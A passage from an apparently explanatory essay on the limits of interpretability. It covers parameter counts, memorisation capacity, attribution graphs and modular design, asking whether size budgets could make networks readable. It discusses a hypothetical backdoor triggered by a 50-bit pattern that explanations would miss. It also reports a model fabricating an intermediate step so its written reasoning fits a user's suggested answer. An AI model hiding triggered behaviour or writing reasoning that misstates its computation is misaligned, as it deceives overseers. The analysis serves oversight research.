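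These figures exclude the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. According to ApX, a site that lists model specifications, Mistral Large 3 has 61 layers, each with 128 attention heads that work on lists of 128 numbers. At those sizes, each earlier token adds roughly 4 million operations, so attention would about double the total in a text of 20,000 tokens.

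Even the smallest model in the table performs six million times as many operations per token as the 1,000 steps a determined expert might manage. For Mistral Large 4, the factor is about 100 million. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Mistral Large 4 has more than 10,000 times that many parameters in total.

Deployed models may be much larger than their tasks require, since companies choose sizes that train well and nobody can prove how small a model could be. But even if a developer could remove 999 of every 1,000 active weights from Mistral Large 4 without harming its performance, a person would still need three years per token to work through the remaining 49 million.

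Whether to count active or total parameters depends on the question, as does whether to measure a decision tree by one path or by its full size. A reader who wants to explain one token can ignore the experts that the model didn't use, but finding out whether the model ever does a certain thing means considering all of them. Each time the model chooses four experts out of 128, there are about 10.7 million possible combinations.

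In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the "interpretability gap", their term for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how the models do it, may widen as models grow.

### Why knowledge takes up space

A general-purpose model has to store a lot of facts, and arbitrary facts take up space however the network encodes them. Researchers measure this space by training models on invented facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes one version, in which a program makes up biographies by choosing each person's attributes at random and fitting them into sentence templates. The attributes have about 213 trillion possible combinations, so each biography contains about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. The researchers estimate how many of these bits a trained model has retained,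 counting partial knowledge, and divide by the number of parameters.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that Allen-Zhu and Li found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter using invented facts. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained models on random data, which contains no patterns, so any success at predicting it had to come from memorisation. As they added data, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off.

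*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* treats the newer figure as a refinement and gives a range of 2 to 4 bits. But the two experiments measured somewhat different abilities, recalling facts about named people and reproducing random sequences. Morris and colleagues also trained no model larger than 1.5 billion parameters, so applying their figure to a trillion-parameter model is an extrapolation.

At these rates, a model needs between 13 and 24 million parameters to store a million of the invented biographies. Sparse models already became hard to keep interpretable at close to that size, although a sparse weight may store a different number of bits from a dense one. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites a 2024 estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Mistral Large 4 has about that many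 parameters in total.

A better design might store more bits per parameter, but it couldn't make the network's description short. Suppose a network correctly answers a million questions whose answers came from coin tosses. A short program could run it on each question in turn and write down the answers. The network and the program together would be a description of the whole list, and almost no list of a million coin tosses has a description much shorter than a million bits. So the network's description must be nearly that long. Repeating its layers in a loop doesn't help, because extra loops add no information to the weights.

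Real facts are more predictable than coin tosses. Someone born in Lyon probably speaks French, and a model can store that rule once instead of storing a language for each person born there. But most dates, names and telephone numbers don't follow from anything else. About 210 of the invented biographies would fill a limit of 10,000 bits, leaving no room for rules about how to use them.

### Keeping facts in a separate store

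The telephone directory described earlier is long but easy to use. A designer could likewise put a network's facts in a readable store of any length and apply strict size and depth limits only to the part that computes.

Suppose a user asks which river runs through the city where Marie Curie was born. The computing part looks up her birthplace and gets Warsaw, then looks up Warsaw's river and gets the Vistula. In a sorted store with a billion entries, each lookup takes at most 30 comparisons. A reader can check both entries and correct a wrong one without retraining.

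Ordinary models already separate facts from computation to some extent. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* summarises research describing feed-forward layers as memories in which certain input patterns trigger certain stored values. Researchers have traced individual facts to particular neurons and edited them. But these entries consist of weights, so a reader can't look through them like a directory.

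In 2021, DeepMind tested RETRO, a language model that looks up passages in an external database of two trillion tokens. It predicted text about as well as GPT-3 on a standard collection, with a twenty-fifth as many parameters. But the whole system takes more bits to describe, because the database alone takes about 34 trillion bits at 17 bits per token, compared with 2.8 trillion for GPT-3's weights at 16 bits each. RETRO's training also did nothing to keep facts out of its weights. The database made a much smaller network possible, but a person would still need more than 400 years per token to work through its roughly 7 billion parameters.

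A model whose facts have been moved into tables still has to interpret the question and phrase the answer. For example, "runs through" can describe a river, and "born" calls for a place or a date. Some of this information could go into tables too. About 2 billion of the 8 billion parameters that Mistral Small 4 uses per token are in its embedding and output layers, which hold a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Each list belongs to one token, but a list of numbers is much harder to read than an entry such as "Warsaw". How small the rest of the model could become is an open question.

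The store would also need rules about what its entries can be. If they were instructions, as in Loom, the computing part would be a small machine that runs whatever program the store contains. The number of lookups needs a limit too, since the five-state machine described earlier runs for 47 million steps on a table of ten simple entries.

### Explaining one output at a time

A budget could apply to the explanation of a single output rather than to the whole model. Anthropic's attribution graphs are an example. To build them, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a replacement for a model's feed-forward layers that is made of units called features. Few features are active on any one token, and many correspond to something a person would recognise, such as Texas. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, the largest replacement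 has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

To explain the output on one prompt, the researchers fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. Wherever the replacement's results differ from the original's, they add an error node that makes up the difference, so the corrected replacement gives exactly the original output. With the attention patterns fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, words in the prompt and error nodes. The graph has a node for each feature, word and error, and an edge for each contribution.

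*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used such graphs to study Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it used the intermediate step on this prompt.

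The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the parts with the least influence on the output. What remains often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. For one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, they report four levels of pruning:

| Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
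| 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and words still in the graph. Of the four graphs, only the 27-node graph clearly fits within a budget of 50 steps, and by this measure it leaves 42% unexplained.

Even before pruning, the graphs leave out part of the computation. In a representative graph for an 18-layer research model, completeness was 0.80. By a stricter measure, 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt and 39% from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. On a test that left out easy tokens, the replacement model without its prompt-specific corrections chose the same next token as the original only half the time.

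Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the method works, a trained researcher usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours. Even then, Lindsey and colleagues say the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Many failures come from fixing the attention patterns. For example, if a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this answer, but not why the model attended to it. The model probably did so because the word before it was also "Aunt". Error nodes cause other failures. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes on the request's words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the reason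 for the refusal.

Anthropic has since released tools that let others produce such graphs for popular open-weight models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

### What a set of explanations leaves unproved

Even if the method improved until every prompt had a complete and correct graph with at most 50 nodes, the model could still contain almost anything. In a table of a million coin tosses, for example, each output has a very short explanation, such as "the input selects this entry, and the entry is 1." Limiting the size of each output's explanation therefore doesn't exclude arbitrary tables or give a reader a general rule to learn.

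A model could also behave normally on every input except those that contain a particular 50-bit pattern. For all other inputs, a correct graph could show only the normal computation, because the features that detect the pattern would be inactive and attribution graphs leave out inactive features by default. Ameisen and colleagues found a harmless case. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names switch them off. To explain why Haiku answers a question about a name it wrongly treats as familiar, a researcher has to know about the features that were switched off. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts with real and invented names, which only works for someone who already suspects what to compare.

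Checking every possible input is impossible. ApX lists a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens for Mistral Large 3, which allows about 10^51 different ten-token texts. Random samples can support claims about typical inputs, but not about rare ones.

To get a guarantee, researchers would have to state which inputs each explanation covers and show that together the explanations cover every input. The number of explanations would then count towards the size limit, like the number of leaves in a decision tree.

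Ameisen and colleagues came closest to this with addition, where they could examine all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the connections between features active on these problems made sense. For instance, features that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 promote answers ending in 5. The researchers still mislabelled some features when they had only text examples to work from. They found these mistakes by checking against the full set of problems, but most subjects have no such complete set.

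Researchers found the connections between features hard to understand across prompts, outside a few areas such as arithmetic. They also looked at twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. An explanation of one of these answers might therefore not apply to the others, even though the answers are the same.

Designers could instead set a limit for each behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, and require one small circuit to account for all its cases. This is stricter than explaining each input separately, and Gao and colleagues attempt it with task circuits. It still requires a definition of the behaviour that covers the cases that matter. A definition based on plainly worded requests would miss scrambled ones.

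Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs", which show that a mechanism operates in a certain context. They also warn that finding nothing dangerous in a model with their methods would be only modest evidence of safety, because they could easily have missed a problem.

### Modules with narrow interfaces

A software engineer might object that nobody simulates a large program in their head either. Programs with millions of lines are manageable because programmers divide them into modules. Someone who calls a sorting function needs to know that it returns the same items in order, but not how it sorts them. On this view, designers should limit the size of each module and the amount of information that passes between modules, and don't need to limit the size of the whole network.

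Modularity is the best argument against a limit on total size, but it depends on conditions that software meets better than trained networks do. Each module needs a contract, a statement of what it does that is much shorter than the module. Someone has to check that the module meets its contract on every permitted input, and modules must affect each other only through their interfaces. With 1,000 modules there are 499,500 pairs, and a reader who couldn't rule out hidden interactions might have to examine all of them.

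A narrow interface makes a module's contract much easier to check. If the module has few input bits and no memory, a computer can test it on every possible input. Modules in current models have much wider interfaces. By ApX's dimensions, each expert in Mistral Large 3 has about 88 million weights and takes in and returns 7,168 numbers, which at 16 bits each makes 114,688 bits of input. The layers also pass information along in a shared list of numbers that every later layer can read and change, much like functions that all use the same global variables. Lindsey and colleagues often found direct connections between features in distant layers.

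Narrow interfaces and correct contracts aren't enough to make a network readable. A NAND gate has a two-bit interface and a perfect contract, yet a circuit of 196,623 such gates can still be an unreadable table. The reader also needs contracts for groups of modules, and for groups of those groups. If every group has ten parts, six levels are enough for a million parts. A reader then has to consult about 60 contracts to answer a question that leads down through one group at each level.

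Programmers can usually write such contracts because they decided what each part was for before they built it. Training involves no such decision, and some functions, such as a random table, have no useful contracts at intermediate levels because what half of the table does can't be described briefly.

Some useful structure forms without anyone planning it. Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by working out the last digit and partly by estimating the size of the sum, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as separate circuits. "Gives the last digit of the sum" is a good contract for the first. Lindsey and colleagues also found that nearly every prompt involves several mechanisms working in parallel, some cooperating and some competing, so a reader would usually need more than one contract even for a simple answer.

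Designers could train networks to meet these conditions, for example by limiting the number of bits that each module receives. They would have to set limits on module size, interface width and the number of parts per group. These limits could allow a much larger network than a limit on total size would, because they are meant to let readers skip most of the network. Experience with sparse training suggests that the loss in performance could be considerable.

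### What a budget would have to count

A network can stay within a size or depth limit and still do the work the limit was meant to exclude, for example by storing answers in the digits of its weights. The number 0.375 is 0.0110 in binary, and the four digits after the point are the outputs of XOR for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. To look up the output for 10, the third input, a network can multiply the number by 4 to get 1.5, drop the whole part, and test whether the remaining 0.5 is at least one half. It is, so the output is 1. A single weight with 65,536 binary digits can store any function of 16 bits this way.

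A limit on the number of weights therefore needs a limit on their precision. Large models can already keep to this second limit. ApX lists a four-bit format for Mistral Large 3, and the capacity estimates suggest that models store only 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The values that units pass to each other need a similar limit, since a high-precision value can encode a table as easily as a weight can.

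A model can also move work into the text it generates. As with Huginn, depth adds up across tokens, so a model with 61 layers runs 610,000 layers in sequence to write 10,000 tokens. The text also serves as memory, and 10,000 tokens from Mistral Large 3's vocabulary can store up to 170,000 bits.

People can read this text, but it isn't necessarily a record of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues describe a case in which a user suggested an answer to a problem and Haiku worked backwards from it, making up an intermediate result that would lead to that answer. Someone who read only the text would have seen an ordinary calculation. The budget therefore has to include the steps taken to produce the text, even if the text is easy to follow.

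The size of an explanation can be understated in the same way. The acronym graph has as few as 27 nodes because each node refers to a feature in a large dictionary, and a label such as "Texas" is only a rough summary of when that feature is active. A reader who accepts the labels has 27 things to understand, but checking them also requires examining the weights that define each feature and the attention patterns that the graph takes as given.

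Finally, a model may call a search engine, a calculator or another model. If the designer includes these tools in the guarantee, their size and running time count towards the budget. Otherwise, the guarantee can cover only what the network does with each possible reply, and a tiny network that forwards every question to Mistral Large 4 would meet almost any size limit.
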